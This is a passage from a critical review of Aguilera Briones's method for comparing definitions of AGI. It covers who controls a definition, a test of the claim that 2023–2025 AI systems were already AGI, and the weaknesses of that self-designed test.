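Of these, the limit on operations is the crudest account of intelligence but the easiest for an outsider to check. The contract had the most elaborate certification, but the public could not inspect its full definition or appeal a verdict. Aguilera Briones points out that the companies could renegotiate the clause when it no longer suited them, whereas a country that bases its laws on someone else's definition has no say when that definition changes. He wants each country to be able to dispute a borrowed definition, judge for itself whether a system meets it, and refuse revisions, though he doesn't expect every country to write its own.

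He tried his method on the claim that the AI systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. A definition based on performance at chosen tasks could support the claim. Definitions based on a full profile of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns, did not support it. Under a definition based on replacing workers, the result was unclear without evidence about jobs. The claim therefore can't be settled until someone chooses a definition. That conclusion seems right, but a scoring system is hardly necessary to reach it.

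This was a weak test of the method, for reasons Aguilera Briones acknowledges. He invented the criteria, chose the definitions, assigned the scores and constructed the claim himself. He also devised the alternative grouping he used to check that his result didn't depend on his categories. He discloses that he would benefit professionally if his framework were adopted. Nobody has yet shown that two people applying his rules separately would reach the same scores. The wording of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would be a good first test of this, because he didn't choose it and its meaning could one day matter in court.
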